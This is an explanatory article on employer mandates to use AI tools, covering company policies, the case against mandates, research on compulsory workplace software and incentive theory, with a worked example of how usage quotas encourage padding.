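# Should employers require staff to use AI? Mandates, outcome targets and funded tools

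## What it means to require AI use, and the argument against it

An AI mandate is an employer's rule that staff must use artificial intelligence tools, backed by a sanction or a reward. The tools are mostly large language models, which write text and computer code in response to typed instructions (prompts), and the chatbots, coding assistants and agents that companies build on them. Agents work through long tasks with little supervision. Employers have always told staff which software to use, but the rules that spread from 2025 onwards are more unusual because they require people to use a general-purpose technology and often leave them to work out what to use it for.

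Technology and consulting firms led the way in requiring staff to use AI. Some employers now require each worker to use a set number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes, and by which suppliers usually bill), and others require a set amount of time on AI platforms, according to a November 2026 Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026). One reason is that managers want to see staff use what the company has bought. Companies spend an estimated $4,000 to $5,000 per employee a year on AI platforms and coding assistants, according to Rediff's *AI Skills Enter Employee Performance Reviews* (2026).

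Critics answer that a firm should set demanding goals for results, pay for the tools and the time to learn them, and leave the method to staff. *Against AI Mandates*, an essay of 11 September 2025, says leaders should rely on "convincing, not coercing". Whether that is right depends a good deal on what counts as coercing, since employers have given very different policies the same name.

### From access to dismissal

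An employer who wants more AI use can choose among seven policies, here in rough order of pressure.

1. Access. The employer allows the tools, or buys licences, and does nothing more.
2. Encouragement. Managers praise AI use, pass round good examples and hand out small prizes. Mimecast, a cybersecurity company, raffled off AirPods to get early sign-ups for AI training, as Stoller (2026) reported in *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*.
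3. Funded tools. The employer supplies licences, training and paid hours to learn in, and imposes no duty to use any of it. The paid hours matter: a worker with a licence and a full diary has a tool and no chance to learn it.
4. A forced trial. Use is compulsory for a short, fixed period, after which staff choose freely.
5. AI use as a review criterion. Managers weigh it along with everything else when they decide on ratings, pay or promotion.
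6. A usage target with penalties. The University of Hong Kong's teaching case, HKU (2026), describes a medical-technology company where hardly anyone used the AI platform. On 31 March 2025 the chief executive's office ordered all staff away from the production line to make at least 200 "effective queries" a month. The company checked the logs, and anyone who fell below 180 for the first time got a formal warning.
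7. Dismissal for non-use. Managers at the payments firm Block reportedly told employees to use AI for coding or risk a layoff, according to Radical Compliance's *The Many Risks of Mandating Employee AI Usage* (2026).

Under the first three policies, a worker can ignore AI without breaking a rule. The last three are mandates, and a forced trial is a mandate with an end date. The order is rough, because a review criterion that blocks a promotion may hurt a worker more than a quota whose first penalty is a warning letter. Firms also combine policies, and those that push hardest for AI use often spend heavily on tools too.

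An outcome target sets a required result, such as a sales figure or an error rate, and leaves the method to the worker or the team, so it is not a requirement to use AI. The target can be lenient or harsh, but employers judge people on what they deliver, and someone who reaches it with only a spreadsheet has met it.

In practice, employers tend to combine AI mandates with outcome targets. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Micha Kaufman, founder of the freelance marketplace Fiverr, told staff to double or triple their output, a crude outcome target. He also told them to strive to automate their jobs and said that new hires must be proficient in AI. Mimecast combines the two more subtly. It ties bonuses partly to company-level results, and Tim Seamans, its vice-president of AI acceleration, told Stoller that those targets do not require AI. But managers also factor AI into performance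 reviews, and software agents send them regular reports on each employee's AI use. Seamans expects people without an "AI-native mindset" to drift towards a poor rating, so a worker who met every goal by older methods might still be rated poorly.

### Tool standards, and the awkward case of 37signals

A tool standard requires everyone who works on the same thing to use one shared system, because each person's use is worth less to the firm when colleagues use something else. For example, if half an accounts department keeps its ledger in one program and half in another, nobody has a complete ledger. Few critics of AI mandates object to tool standards, and the argument against mandates would be much less plausible if it ruled them out.

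The line is hard to draw at 37signals, the software company that makes the project-management program Basecamp. The company made Linux the default for its developers but let anyone with a strong preference keep a Mac. About a year later, in the summer of 2025, its co-owner and chief technology officer, David Heinemeier Hansson, announced a stricter rule in *Moving to Omarchy*. Operations staff and Ruby programmers had three years to move to Omarchy, a version of Linux that he had built. The rule exempted teams that need Macs for their work, as well as support and administrative staff, and designers were invited to switch but not required to. A programmer who could not make the change could get a waiver, but only after a "proper, determined effort" of at least two weeks and a temporary drop in productivity.

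Hansson was open that this was a mandate. In *All-in on Omarchy at 37signals* (2025), he wrote that nobody minds when "the company mandate is to use Macs or Windows". On the company's podcast, an interviewer read him a critic's complaint: "Mandating Ruby is not the same as mandating Linux and you know it." He replied, in the transcript 37signals published, that a chief technology officer's job is to choose the company's technology. He added that the company already requires its programmers to use Rails, the web application framework he created, and that Omarchy was now the company's own product in the same sense. If all the programmers run it, they all improve the same set-up and share the fixes.

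The critic had a point, though. Programmers working on the same application can mostly use different operating systems without the serious problem that different frameworks would cause, and 37signals had been running such a mixture of systems. Hansson's other main reason was speed. He said the tests for one of the company's applications take almost twice as long on the fastest Mac as on the Linux desktop he recommends. That may well be true, but it is a claim that a tool makes each person more productive, and employers make the same claim about AI. The waiver rule is also a forced trial, justified by the thought that first impressions mislead. Hansson said that his own first three days on Linux were brutal and that by the end of the second week he wondered what the fuss had been about.

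The Omarchy rule is partly a tool standard and partly a requirement about method. *Against AI Mandates* accepts it because such rules "set environmental constraints that focus development", and asks whether the same is true of a rule to use AI. It usually isn't, because a manager can check once whether a laptop runs Omarchy, but a rule to "use AI" doesn't specify a shared tool, and staff can comply to varying degrees, so someone has to keep measuring compliance.

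There are exceptions, and Google has examples of both kinds of rule. It restricts staff to approved internal AI systems, partly to protect confidential information, according to People Matters' *Google increases pressure on employees to adopt AI*. This is a pure tool standard, since it governs which AI staff may use but not whether they use any. Google has also told some sales staff to use internal systems that record calls and take notes. If colleagues rely on those notes, that rule looks more like the shared ledger than a quota of prompts.

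### What employers announced

Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, wrote the memo that set the pattern for requiring AI use. He sent it to staff in late March 2025 and posted it publicly in early April, when it had begun to leak; Fortune (2025) reported it on 8 April. Its title was "Reflexive AI usage is now a baseline expectation at Shopify". The memo told staff that AI exploration should dominate the prototype phase of every project, that questions about AI use would go into performance and peer reviews, and that before asking for more people, "teams must demonstrate why they cannot get what they want done using AI". Lütke also listed the tools already available to everyone, including the coding assistants Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. He set no quota. The reviews ask about use, and their stated purpose is to give feedback on a skill that he thought people abandon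 too early. The research firm Forrester approved of much of this but objected to the word "reflexive". Its *What You Can Learn From Shopify's CEO's Memo On Workforce AI* advises being "judicious, not reflexive".

*'No Longer Optional'* (Davis, 2025) reports that Julia Liuson, who ran Microsoft's developer division, wrote to managers in June 2025 that "using AI is no longer optional". She asked them to include AI use in their "holistic reflections on an individual's performance and impact", a phrase quoted in UNLEASH's *'AI is no longer optional' at Microsoft* (2025). Her instruction was narrower than the headlines it produced, since it came from one division president and let managers decide how much weight to give AI use, though Microsoft was reportedly considering formal metrics.

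Meta's head of people, Janelle Gale, told staff on 13 November 2025 that performance reviews from 2026 would assess their "AI-driven impact", according to HR Grapevine's *'Core priority'* (2025). Staff were expected to use AI to deliver results and build productive tools, but this would not affect their 2025 reviews, according to The Daily Star's *Meta to measure employee performance by 'AI impact'* (2025). By February 2026 the rule was in force and affected bonuses and promotions. Some employees objected that it penalised specialists whose work offers few uses for AI, eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026) reported. Although the policy was to assess impact, some of Meta's tools measured use. The company had built dashboards of AI use by team, and Barth (2026), summarising the Wall Street Journal, wrote that it tracked how many lines of code engineers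 produced with AI help.

Google first included AI use in software engineers' reviews in 2026, Barth noted in the same summary. It then extended the practice to other staff. A spokesperson told Business Insider that managers of technical and non-technical teams can choose whether to evaluate people on their AI use, and some sales employees described informal weekly quotas, according to People Matters.

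The large professional-services firms have been more open about counting AI use. KPMG already tracked staff through data from tools such as Microsoft's Copilot when it announced that 2026 reviews would assess how well people had met the firm's AI objectives, as Booth (2025) reported in *KPMG Staff to Be Rated on AI Usage in Yearly Performance Reviews*. "Monitoring is not for policing's sake," said Samantha Gloede, one of its executives. In its US advisory business, which has about 10,000 people, many staff have a target of using AI on roughly three working days in four. One employee said that running a single prompt could count as a day's use. KPMG describes the scheme as encouragement, according to People Matters' *KPMG sets 75% AI usage target for employees via internal dashboard*. That may be a fair description of the dashboard alone, but it is harder to defend if reviewers see the figures.

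Accenture went further in February 2026, when it told associate directors and senior managers that promotion to leadership would require "regular adoption" of AI, and it began to collect some senior employees' weekly log-ins. The Irish Times' *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools* (2026) quotes an internal email as saying that "use of our key tools will be a visible input to talent discussions". The rule exempts staff in twelve European countries and the division that works on US federal contracts. In September 2025 Julie Sweet, the chief executive, had spoken of "exiting" people for whom retraining "is not a viable path for the skills we need". Press accounts often pair that remark with the promotion rule, but she was describing dismissal for lacking a skill, which is much more ordinary than dismissal for too few log-ins.

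Some employers count log-ins, active days or queries, while Meta asks for evidence of impact, and Shopify and Microsoft let colleagues or managers judge AI use. Rules about impact are better designed than counts, because a log-in is evidence of almost nothing, but they still require staff to use AI. If a review gives credit for AI-driven impact, an engineer who removes a hundred bugs by hand earns none on that line, while one who removes sixty with an AI assistant does. An outcome target would rank the first engineer higher.

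A few firms have chosen not to require AI use or have stopped requiring it. Gilroy Mathew, chief operating officer of the IT company UST, told Rediff that the company does "not treat AI usage as a standard or a mandatory performance metric" and looks at productivity and quality. *'I'm not going to force you'* (Munis, 2026) reports that the language-learning company Duolingo dropped AI use from its reviews in April 2026.

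### The argument

The case against mandates has no single canonical text. Put together from the people who make it, it runs like this:

1. Employers want results, and counting AI use distorts the pursuit of them.
2. The value of AI varies by task and by person, and staff often see where it helps better than their managers do.
3. Once the employer has paid for tools and learning time, most staff adopt AI where it pays.
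4. Compulsion has costs of its own.
5. A demanding outcome target supplies enough pressure.

So firms should set results, fund tools and not require use.

*Against AI Mandates* supplies most of the argument against requiring AI use. Under the first premise, it argues that workers whose one job was to build good products now have a second job, proving that they use AI, which produces "a lot of theater". Arvind Karunakaran, who studies management at Stanford University, made the same point to the Washington Post: "You can consume a lot of tokens without creating a lot of value." He does not deny that AI is useful, and the essay describes daily benefits from it.

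A serious reply to the first premise is that the employer may want staff to build skill this year and produce results later. On that view, counting AI use is like counting training hours, which is a poor measure but not an absurd one while people are still learning. *Against AI Mandates* partly concedes this when it grants that leaders who push AI have the long-term interests of the business in mind, but it argues that they should build that skill directly by teaching people.

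The second premise combines two claims, and the argument needs both. The first, that AI suits some tasks and not others, is hardly disputed, and the specialists at Meta were making the same point. The second, that the worker is often the best judge of which tasks those are, does not follow from the first. Workers know the task, but they may not know the tool, and someone who tried a chatbot once in 2024 and gave up is judging AI by a product that no longer exists. How often workers are the best judges is an empirical question.

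In support of the third premise, Anil Dash (2025) observed that people were already picking up AI tools on their own because they found them useful. *Against AI Mandates* holds that people "committed to their craft" will adopt whatever helps them do more with less, provided someone shows them the benefit. Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, rejected this in his memo. The company had supplied the tools and he had spent months inviting everyone to experiment with them, but he concluded that the invitation had been "too much of a suggestion". The Hong Kong teaching case starts from a similar disappointment, and executives at the big accounting firms told the Financial Times that senior partners were harder to win over than junior staff. This evidence does not quite refute the premise, which assumes that staff get time to learn as well as tools, so a firm that only buys licences has not tried the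 policy that the critics recommend.

The harm described in the fourth premise is mostly to goodwill. According to the Post, Karunakaran's research found that mandates may raise productivity in the short term, but that employees later tend to feel devalued and look for ways to comply only superficially. *Against AI Mandates* adds that a mandate casts doubt on the firm's trust in the people it hired. One person at Accenture who was not subject to the promotion rule told the Financial Times that they would "quit immediately" if it applied to them, though such threats are easy to make. Nobody disputes that mandates do some harm to goodwill, so it matters more how large the harm is and whether it lasts beyond the first few months of a new rule.

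The fifth premise rests on an argument in *Against AI Mandates*. If AI makes people much more productive, those who use it well will soon be the most productive people and teams, and the firm can reward them for that. If no such difference appears, the firm had no reason to require the tool. This argument works only where a firm can see who is productive, which in many jobs it cannot. At Mimecast, Seamans called the company targets "almost unachievable" without AI. If he is right, the targets should be enough to make employees use it, yet the company still sends managers reports on each employee's use. Its managers seem not to fully trust the targets to have that effect, perhaps because a company-wide goal puts so little pressure on any one person.

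The essay is somewhat inconsistent on this point. It suggests that a firm shouldn't care whether someone works faster because of AI or because of fewer distractions, but then recommends rewarding people who show how AI made them more productive, which is close to Meta's rule. Applying the argument strictly would mean rewarding the gain whatever its cause, and perhaps paying people separately for teaching colleagues what they had learned.

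Of the five premises, the first, second and fourth concern the drawbacks of mandates. An employer could accept all three and still issue a mandate, on the ground that clumsy use of a valuable tool is better than no use. The third and fifth premises answer that objection: the firm can have the benefits without a mandate. Each can partly make up for a weakness in the other. If staff take up AI gladly, they don't need pressure from a target, and their enthusiasm hardly matters if the target is hard enough. The argument fails if both of these premises are false.

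The conclusion is also broader than some of its premises support. It rules out every kind of required use, from Block's threat to a compulsory two-week trial, but the first and fourth premises apply only weakly to the trial. Few people will bother to build a system for faking their prompts if the rule expires in two weeks, and resentment has less time to set in. The case against such a trial depends almost entirely on the third premise, and on whether people would have learned the same thing without being forced. Charity Majors, of the software company Honeycomb, defends mandates on different grounds in charity.wtf's *In defense of AI mandates*, as a way to pay for a coordinated change on a tight timetable.

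## What research on earlier compulsory workplace systems found

Employers required staff to use particular software long before AI assistants existed, and researchers in information systems, the branch of management studies concerned with computers at work, followed many of those projects. Most started from the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis set out in his 1986 doctoral thesis at MIT. The model explains a person's use of a system by two beliefs. Perceived usefulness is how much the person thinks the system would improve their performance at work, and perceived ease of use is how free of effort they think it would be. These beliefs shape the person's attitude to using the system, which shapes their intention to use it, which leads to use. Ease of use also raises perceived usefulness, since people get more out of a tool that is easy to use. In the model, training, screen design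 and all other factors affect use only through the two beliefs.

Critics of AI mandates assume something very like this model when they say that staff will adopt AI where it is useful. The model implies slightly less adoption than they expect, because in it adoption depends on whether people believe a tool is useful, and some will wrongly think it isn't.

Later versions of the model added more causes. In *A Theoretical Extension of the Technology Acceptance Model*, Viswanath Venkatesh and Davis (2000) added the subjective norm, which is a worker's sense of whether the people who matter to them think they should use the system. In *User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues (2003) compared eight rival models and merged them into one with four causes: expected gains in performance, expected effort, social influence, and "facilitating conditions", meaning the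 help and equipment an organisation provides. The merged model explained about 70% of the variation in people's intentions to use a system, compared with 17% to 53% for the earlier models.

The merged model also includes voluntariness, the extent to which workers see using a system as their own choice. Researchers usually measure it by asking workers, because they may feel free to ignore a rule that nobody enforces.

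### What is left to explain when use is compulsory

Davis designed his model for people who could refuse to use a system. *Non-Discretionary Use of Information System and the Technology Acceptance Model*, Ahmad and Basden's review of attempts to apply it to people who could not refuse, identifies the basic difficulty. If staff must use a system to do their jobs, the amount of use is always 100% and no longer indicates whether the system is any good. Differences between people have to show up instead in how they feel about the system, how much of it they use and what they do to get round it.

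*Issues in Predicting and Explaining Usage Behaviors with the Technology Acceptance Model* (Rawstorne, Jayasuriya and Caputi, 2000) reports a study of nurses whose hospital had made a computerised patient-care system compulsory. On a scale from 1 to 5, the nurses rated how voluntary their use was at an average of 1.95. Since nearly all of them would use the system, the researchers instead asked about three things that managers wanted done with its electronic care plans: updating them as changes occurred, planning care from them, and using them to teach students and new graduates. The nurses stated their intentions within two weeks of the rule taking effect and, two to four months later, reported what they had done.

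The nurses' intentions explained 12% of the variation in planning, 10% in teaching and none in updating. In interviews, nurses said they left updates until the end of the shift because it seemed more efficient, a view they had apparently formed only after they began using the system. A count of log-ins would include these nurses as users, even though a care plan could be hours out of date. The study was small and relied on the nurses' own reports. Although 138 nurses took part, the researchers could match both sets of answers for only 61.

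Venkatesh and colleagues did not find that compulsion weakened the link between intention and use. They studied four organisations, each introducing one new system. Use was voluntary for 119 people, who had an online meeting tool at an entertainment company or a product database at a telecoms company. It was compulsory for 96 others: bank analysts with a tool for evaluating accounts, and accountants in public administration with a new bookkeeping system. Voluntariness scored about 6.5 out of 7 in the first group and 1.5 in the second. The researchers measured use as time recorded in the systems' logs, and the software signed out inactive users, which limited how much idle time was counted. Intention explained 36% to 39% of the variation in use where the system was voluntary and 35% to 39% where it was compulsory.

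The two results can be reconciled because the studies measured different kinds of behaviour. Time spent is a broad measure, and an analyst who has to run every account through a tool can still spend five minutes or fifty using it. Updating a care plan as soon as something changes is a specific act that competes with everything else a nurse is doing. Rawstorne and colleagues expected use to vary even under compulsion, because people differ in their willingness to comply and in how they work with the technology, and organisations differ in how strictly they enforce the rule. Workers under a mandate still make choices about the system, and the model predicts some of those choices fairly well, so the usual claim that it fails under compulsion is too strong. But an employer learns very little from the mere fact that workers use the system.

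Brown, Massey and colleagues (2002), in *Do I really have to?*, tested the acceptance model on a compulsory system at a bank and found that the model's usual relationships did not hold. According to Ahmad and Basden's account of the study, the bank trained its staff and then switched off the old system. Staff who found the new system useful had a better attitude to it, but their attitude had no significant effect on whether they intended to use it. This is unsurprising, because they needed the system to serve customers even if they disliked it. When the researchers left attitude out of the model, ease of use became the main influence on intention, ahead of usefulness.

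Venkatesh and colleagues found nearly the reverse. In their compulsory settings, usefulness was the strongest influence throughout, and ease of use had stopped mattering by the third month. One possible reason for the difference is that the first bank had removed every alternative, so staff's views of the system's usefulness could not affect whether they used it, but they still had to deal with its difficulties all day. Adamson and Shine (2003), whose study of a bank's treasury department Ahmad and Basden also review, found, as at the first bank, that ease of use did more than usefulness to make people satisfied with a compulsory system. Users had helped to design that system at every stage, but within a few months of its launch the department still had high staff turnover and complaints from both front and back office.

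Staff attitudes towards a compulsory system therefore matter even when they don't affect use. Ahmad and Basden list low morale, attempts at sabotage and poor customer service among the possible results when staff are dissatisfied with a system they cannot refuse, and log-in data would not show any of these.

### Social pressure, and how long it lasted

An AI mandate works partly through sanctions and partly because it shows staff what their bosses expect. Three studies compared the effect of such expectations in voluntary and compulsory settings, and their findings were largely consistent.

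The earliest study is *Explaining the role of user participation in information system use*, by Jon Hartwick and Henri Barki (1994). The details here come from Kaasbøll's (2005) lecture notes on the paper. Hartwick and Barki sent questionnaires to 1,059 prospective users of new systems in Canada before development began, and had 127 usable responses after the systems were in place. Among the 62 compulsory users, the subjective norm (what people believe others who matter to them expect) was important, while taking part in the system's development made no difference to use. Among the 58 voluntary users, those who had taken on responsibility during development used the system more. These findings call for caution because many respondents were lost, and people who answer a second questionnaire about a system may not be typical of its users.

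Venkatesh and Davis followed 156 people at four organisations, two with voluntary systems and two with compulsory ones, and questioned them before the system arrived and again one and three months after. The subjective norm, meaning people's sense that others who mattered to them thought they should use the system, directly affected their intention to use it only where use was compulsory. This effect weakened as people gained experience.

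The 2003 study repeated this design and measured how much the effect faded. In one of the models it tested, the coefficient for the subjective norm in organisations where use was compulsory was 0.20 just after training and 0.21 a month later. By the third month it had fallen to 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean no relationship. In the voluntary organisations it never rose above 0.08. Over the same three months, the coefficient for perceived usefulness under compulsion rose from 0.42 to 0.60, almost exactly its level among people who had a choice. By the third month, staff who had begun partly because others expected it were judging the system much as volunteers did.

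Colleagues' opinions also matter when use is voluntary, but Venkatesh and Davis argued that they then work indirectly, by changing what a person believes about the tool or by giving its users some prestige. When use is compulsory, people may also comply without changing their minds, and this is the effect that seems to wear off.

In the University of Arkansas' *Making The Horse Drink*, Davis concludes from the 2000 study that "mandatory, compliance-based approaches are less effective over time" and recommends that employers raise a system's prestige and demonstrate its benefits. The data support a narrower conclusion, that other people's expectations lost their influence on workers' intentions. They do not show that workers used the system less, and in the 2003 study intention predicted use just as well at the end as at the beginning. The result could equally support a mandate, which may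 matter in the first weeks and become unnecessary once people can judge the system for themselves.

These comparisons are also limited because nobody randomly assigned workers to compulsory or voluntary use, and employers tend to require different kinds of software from those they leave optional. Venkatesh and colleagues compared a compulsory bookkeeping system and account-evaluation tool with an optional meeting tool and reference database, so some of the difference they attributed to compulsion may come from the software. The two studies that best document the fading also share an author team and nearly the same design, so they are not fully independent of each other.

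### Power and the growth of resistance

The acceptance models explain resistance mostly by low ratings of a system's usefulness or ease of use. M. Lynne Markus offered a different explanation in *Power, Politics, and MIS Implementation* (1983). She considered three possible causes: traits of the people, such as a dislike of change; flaws in the system, such as clumsy design; and the interaction between the system's design and the organisation using it, especially how power is distributed there.

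Her main case was a financial information system at a large company. Accountants in the divisions had previously kept their own books and sent summaries to head office. The new system collected every transaction in a central database that head-office accountants could search. The head-office accountants were pleased with it, but the divisional accountants, who had lost control over what head office could see, complained, and some kept up their old ledgers alongside it. A general dislike of computers cannot easily explain why one group of accountants welcomed the system and another resisted it. Better training would have done little to change the divisional accountants' minds either, because they objected to the access that the system successfully gave head office.

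*A Multilevel Model of Resistance to Information Technology Implementation* (2005), by Liette Lapointe and Suzanne Rivard, adds an account of how resistance develops. It reconstructs how three hospitals introduced clinical information systems, focusing on the doctors. At first, each doctor judged the system by how it was likely to affect his or her own work, and the group's resistance was just the sum of these individual reactions. In the later stages, if events brought the doctors' standing as a group into question, they began to resist together.

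What staff resisted could also change. Doctors who had first objected to the system itself later objected to what it meant for their position relative to other groups in the hospital. When the conflict was with the people promoting the system, the doctors turned against those people. If an employer responds at that stage by improving the software, it no longer addresses what staff are objecting to.

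Both works draw on a handful of cases, so they can explain how resistance arises but not how often it does. Still, they give managers a reason to ask who is worse off under a new system before concluding that the objectors are afraid of technology.

### How far the analogy with AI holds

Many of the older systems were tool standards, made compulsory because partial use would damage them, as it would a shared ledger. That reason doesn't apply to most AI assistants. *Managing Change in Mandatory Adoption Situations* (Massey, Montoya-Weiss and Brown, 1997), an earlier paper by three of the researchers behind the bank study, followed an especially large case. A holding company had bought nearly 30 banks in about a decade and was moving them all to one platform, so a branch that kept its own system would have defeated the purpose.

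If one analyst drafts reports with a chatbot and another does not, the second analyst's reports are no worse for it and the firm's files are still complete. The firm may lose some productivity, but only in the work of people who don't use the tool. Some AI tools, such as Google's call-recording systems, are closer to the older compulsory systems, and a team that hands its work to shared AI agents may need everyone to keep records in a form the agents can read. The argument from shared data supports requiring those particular tools, but not a general duty to use AI.

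The difference also affects how useful a compulsory minimum is. Research cited by Ahmad and Basden on the large systems that firms use to run their finances and supplies found that use was partly compulsory and partly voluntary. Staff had to do the minimum that their jobs required and could choose to do more. That minimum was useful in itself, because an invoice gets recorded even if the clerk resents entering it. A usage target for AI also sets a minimum, but meeting it doesn't ensure that any work gets done, since two hundred resentful queries to a chatbot may produce nothing of use.

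The acceptance model also needs some changes before it fits AI. *Democratizing Generative AI for Sustainable Competitive Advantage* (Costa, Aparício and Aparício, 2026) points out that "acceptance theory was developed for technologies with deterministic outputs". A bookkeeping program gives the same total each time, so it takes little effort to use once people have learned it, which fits the finding that ease of use stopped mattering within months. An AI assistant may be right on one task and wrong on the next, so the user has to keep checking. The paper counts frequent use without checking as over-reliance, a category that older studies of compulsory systems had little need for. It is a theoretical proposal with no data of its own, but its point about deterministic outputs is hard to dispute.

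Interviews with software developers support the idea that questions based on the 2003 model miss something. *Maybe We Need Some More Examples* (Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2025) studied 27 pairs of developers at a large software company that heavily promotes AI tools. Each pair worked in the same team, at a similar level and in the same programming language, but one member used the coding assistant GitHub Copilot much more than the other. Over two months in spring 2025, the frequent users used it on a median of 33 days and the infrequent users on 5.5. The researchers began with half-hour interviews based on the model's four causes, found that these did not capture why use differed within the pairs, and doubled the length to add new questions.

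Frequent users tended to treat the assistant as a collaborator, experimented with it and tried another approach when it failed. Infrequent users more often saw it as one more feature and gave up quickly. Perceived usefulness still mattered, but it depended on how people worked with the tool, and a demonstration on the team's own everyday tasks could change a developer's mind. The interviews cannot show whether persistence leads to frequent use, or whether people whose tasks happen to suit the assistant get enough early success to make persistence worthwhile.

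Miller and colleagues also mention a survey by Russo that found little sign that an employer's encouragement affected developers' adoption of AI. They find this puzzling because theories of workplace communication predict a stronger effect. It seems less puzzling given the older comparisons, where other people's expectations directly affected intentions to use a system only when use was compulsory.

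The distinction between using a tool at all and using it deeply also applies well to AI. Reich, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption*, surveyed 2,257 employees and analysed the two separately. People whose jobs gave them more autonomy and called for more varied skills were more likely to use AI. How often and for how long they had used it followed a different, less clear pattern. Those who felt that AI was adding to their tasks and responsibilities used it more, perhaps because heavy users see the most change. Because the survey was a single snapshot, it can't establish that a mandate would reduce adoption by reducing autonomy. Senior staff reported more autonomy, and they may simply have more work that AI can help with. Most of the researchers work in the technology industry, several of them at the consultancies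 Avanade and Kyndryl.

The same survey offers a weak test of Markus's theory. An AI mandate can shift power much as the central ledger did. Where an employer logs each person's AI use, managers see working habits that used to be private, and workers who show how much of their job AI can do may weaken their own position. Employees in the survey who feared for their status tended to use AI less deeply, but the relationship was not consistently significant. The theory may still hold in particular workplaces, since an average across thousands of employees would mix people who gain from AI with people who lose by it.

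Lapointe and Rivard's account probably needs more adjustment. Hospital doctors used a common system, saw one another's difficulties with it and were hard to replace, which made collective resistance easier. Someone with a quota of prompts can resist alone and almost invisibly. The KPMG employee, for example, remarked that a single prompt could count as a day's use. But a company-wide AI mandate has a named sponsor, usually the chief executive, so staff may reach the last stage that Lapointe and Rivard describe, turning against the advocates, sooner than the doctors did.

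The finding about support applies more readily to AI. In the 2003 study, people's sense that they had the resources and knowledge to use the system helped predict use, beyond the effect of their intentions, only from the third month. This was true in both voluntary and compulsory settings. Miller and colleagues describe a similar problem among developers, the "Productivity Pressure Paradox", in which managers expect faster work because of AI, and the pressure leaves no time to learn the skills that would make the work faster. A mandate without learning time is likely to make this worse.

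Social pressure on AI users is much less certain to fade on the same timetable. Three months was enough for an accountant to learn what a bookkeeping system could do, but an AI assistant can do more with each new model, so a judgement formed in the spring may be out of date by the autumn. If infrequent users give up as quickly as Miller and colleagues found, a rule that kept them using the tool for a few weeks might give some of them enough experience to judge it properly, or they might do the minimum until the rule lapsed. The older comparisons don't show which is more likely, because they tracked people only while the requirement was in force.

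## Whether AI use is a sound thing to count and reward

The first premise of the case against mandates is that employers want results, and that counting AI use distorts the pursuit of them. Economists and management scholars have studied this kind of distortion since the 1970s, mostly outside AI. Much of their work supports the critics, but it also identifies conditions in which a crude count works better than a measure that looks more sensible.

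### How a reward can miss its purpose

The management scholar Steven Kerr published the classic article on the subject in 1975. The updated version, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), describes an insurance company that wanted its claims staff to pay the right amounts. The company judged their accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Underpaid customers complained, but those who were overpaid often kept quiet, so new staff soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

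Kerr attributes such schemes partly to managers' fascination with "objective" criteria and their habit of rewarding whatever is easiest to see. AI use is tempting to reward for both reasons, because the software logs every query automatically, whereas somebody has to read a report to judge its quality.

Boettger and Greer (1994) defend these schemes in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*. They argue that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that it can then make sense to reward one and hope for the other. An employer could use this argument to defend a usage target, rewarding volume because beginners tend to use AI too little and hoping that professional pride will stop staff from wasting time. This defence depends on pride outweighing the reward, which becomes less likely as the reward grows.

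The British economist Charles Goodhart made a related point about monetary policy, also in 1975, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities rely on it for control. The popular version, Goodhart's law, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". When token totals don't affect ratings, a programmer who uses a lot of tokens has probably found a lot for AI to do, and a manager can learn something from the total. Once the total affects ratings, programmers who have found nothing for AI to do want a high total too, and the manager can no longer tell from it who has found uses for AI. So a firm can't justify a usage target on the grounds that its heaviest users were its best people before it set the target.

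Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) models jobs with several tasks. Rewarding one task makes people work harder at it but draws their attention away from the others. For example, paying teachers by their pupils' test scores might lead them to neglect creative thinking and good writing, which the tests don't cover. In the model, the case for rewarding one activity weakens as the activities competing for the same time become harder to measure. A fixed wage is sometimes best, even when the employer can measure part of the job well. On this argument, an employer that can count AI queries exactly but has only a vague idea of how accurate people's work is should put very little weight on the queries.

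The model also suggests that an employer can encourage AI use by reducing the rewards for whatever competes with it, instead of rewarding AI use directly. Someone whose bonus depends on billable hours loses money by spending a morning learning a new tool. Paid learning time removes that loss without giving anyone a reason to fake their AI use.

An employer often can't pay for what it wants and has to pay for something else. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, shows that such contracts generally fall short of the best possible result, even when workers don't mind risk. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes performance measures by two properties, distortion and risk. Distortion is, roughly, the gap between what raises the measure and what the employer values. Risk comes from anything outside the worker's control that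 moves the measure. A count of queries carries hardly any risk, because anyone can type a query, but it has a lot of distortion. A sales figure is much less distorted but much riskier, because a customer may cancel an order for reasons unrelated to the salesperson.

### A worked example

An invented example illustrates that choice with numbers. Suppose a worker can put effort into useful AI use or into padding, meaning use whose only purpose is to raise the count. Each unit of useful use is worth 10 to the firm, and padding is worth 0. The worker's cost of effort is (*u*² + *p*²)/2 for *u* units of useful use and *p* units of padding, so each extra unit of either kind is more tiring than the one before. The surplus that the firm and the worker share is the value produced, minus the cost of effort, minus an allowance for any risk in the worker's pay.

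The best possible outcome is 10 units of useful AI use and no padding. That produces a value of 100 at a cost of 50, for a surplus of 50.

Now suppose the firm counts all AI use and pays *b* for each unit. Useful use and padding earn the same, so the worker does *b* units of each. The surplus is 10*b* − *b*², which is highest when *b* is 5. The worker then does five units of useful use, worth 50, and five of padding, at a total cost of 25. This leaves a surplus of 25, half of what is possible, even though the firm has set the reward as well as it could. A quota of ten units gives the same result, because the least tiring way to meet it is to do five of each.

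The firm could instead pay the worker a share *s* of the value produced. Padding then earns nothing, so the worker does none. If the firm can measure the value exactly, it can pay the worker the full value of each extra unit and lower the fixed salary to compensate. The surplus is then 50.

But results usually depend partly on luck, and a worker whose pay depends on luck needs some compensation for the risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom put the cost of this risk at half the worker's risk aversion times the variance of their pay. Let *R* be risk aversion times the variance of the measured result. The surplus is then 100*s* − 50*s*² − *Rs*²/2, the best share is 100/(100 + *R*), and the largest surplus the firm can achieve is 5,000/(100 + *R*).

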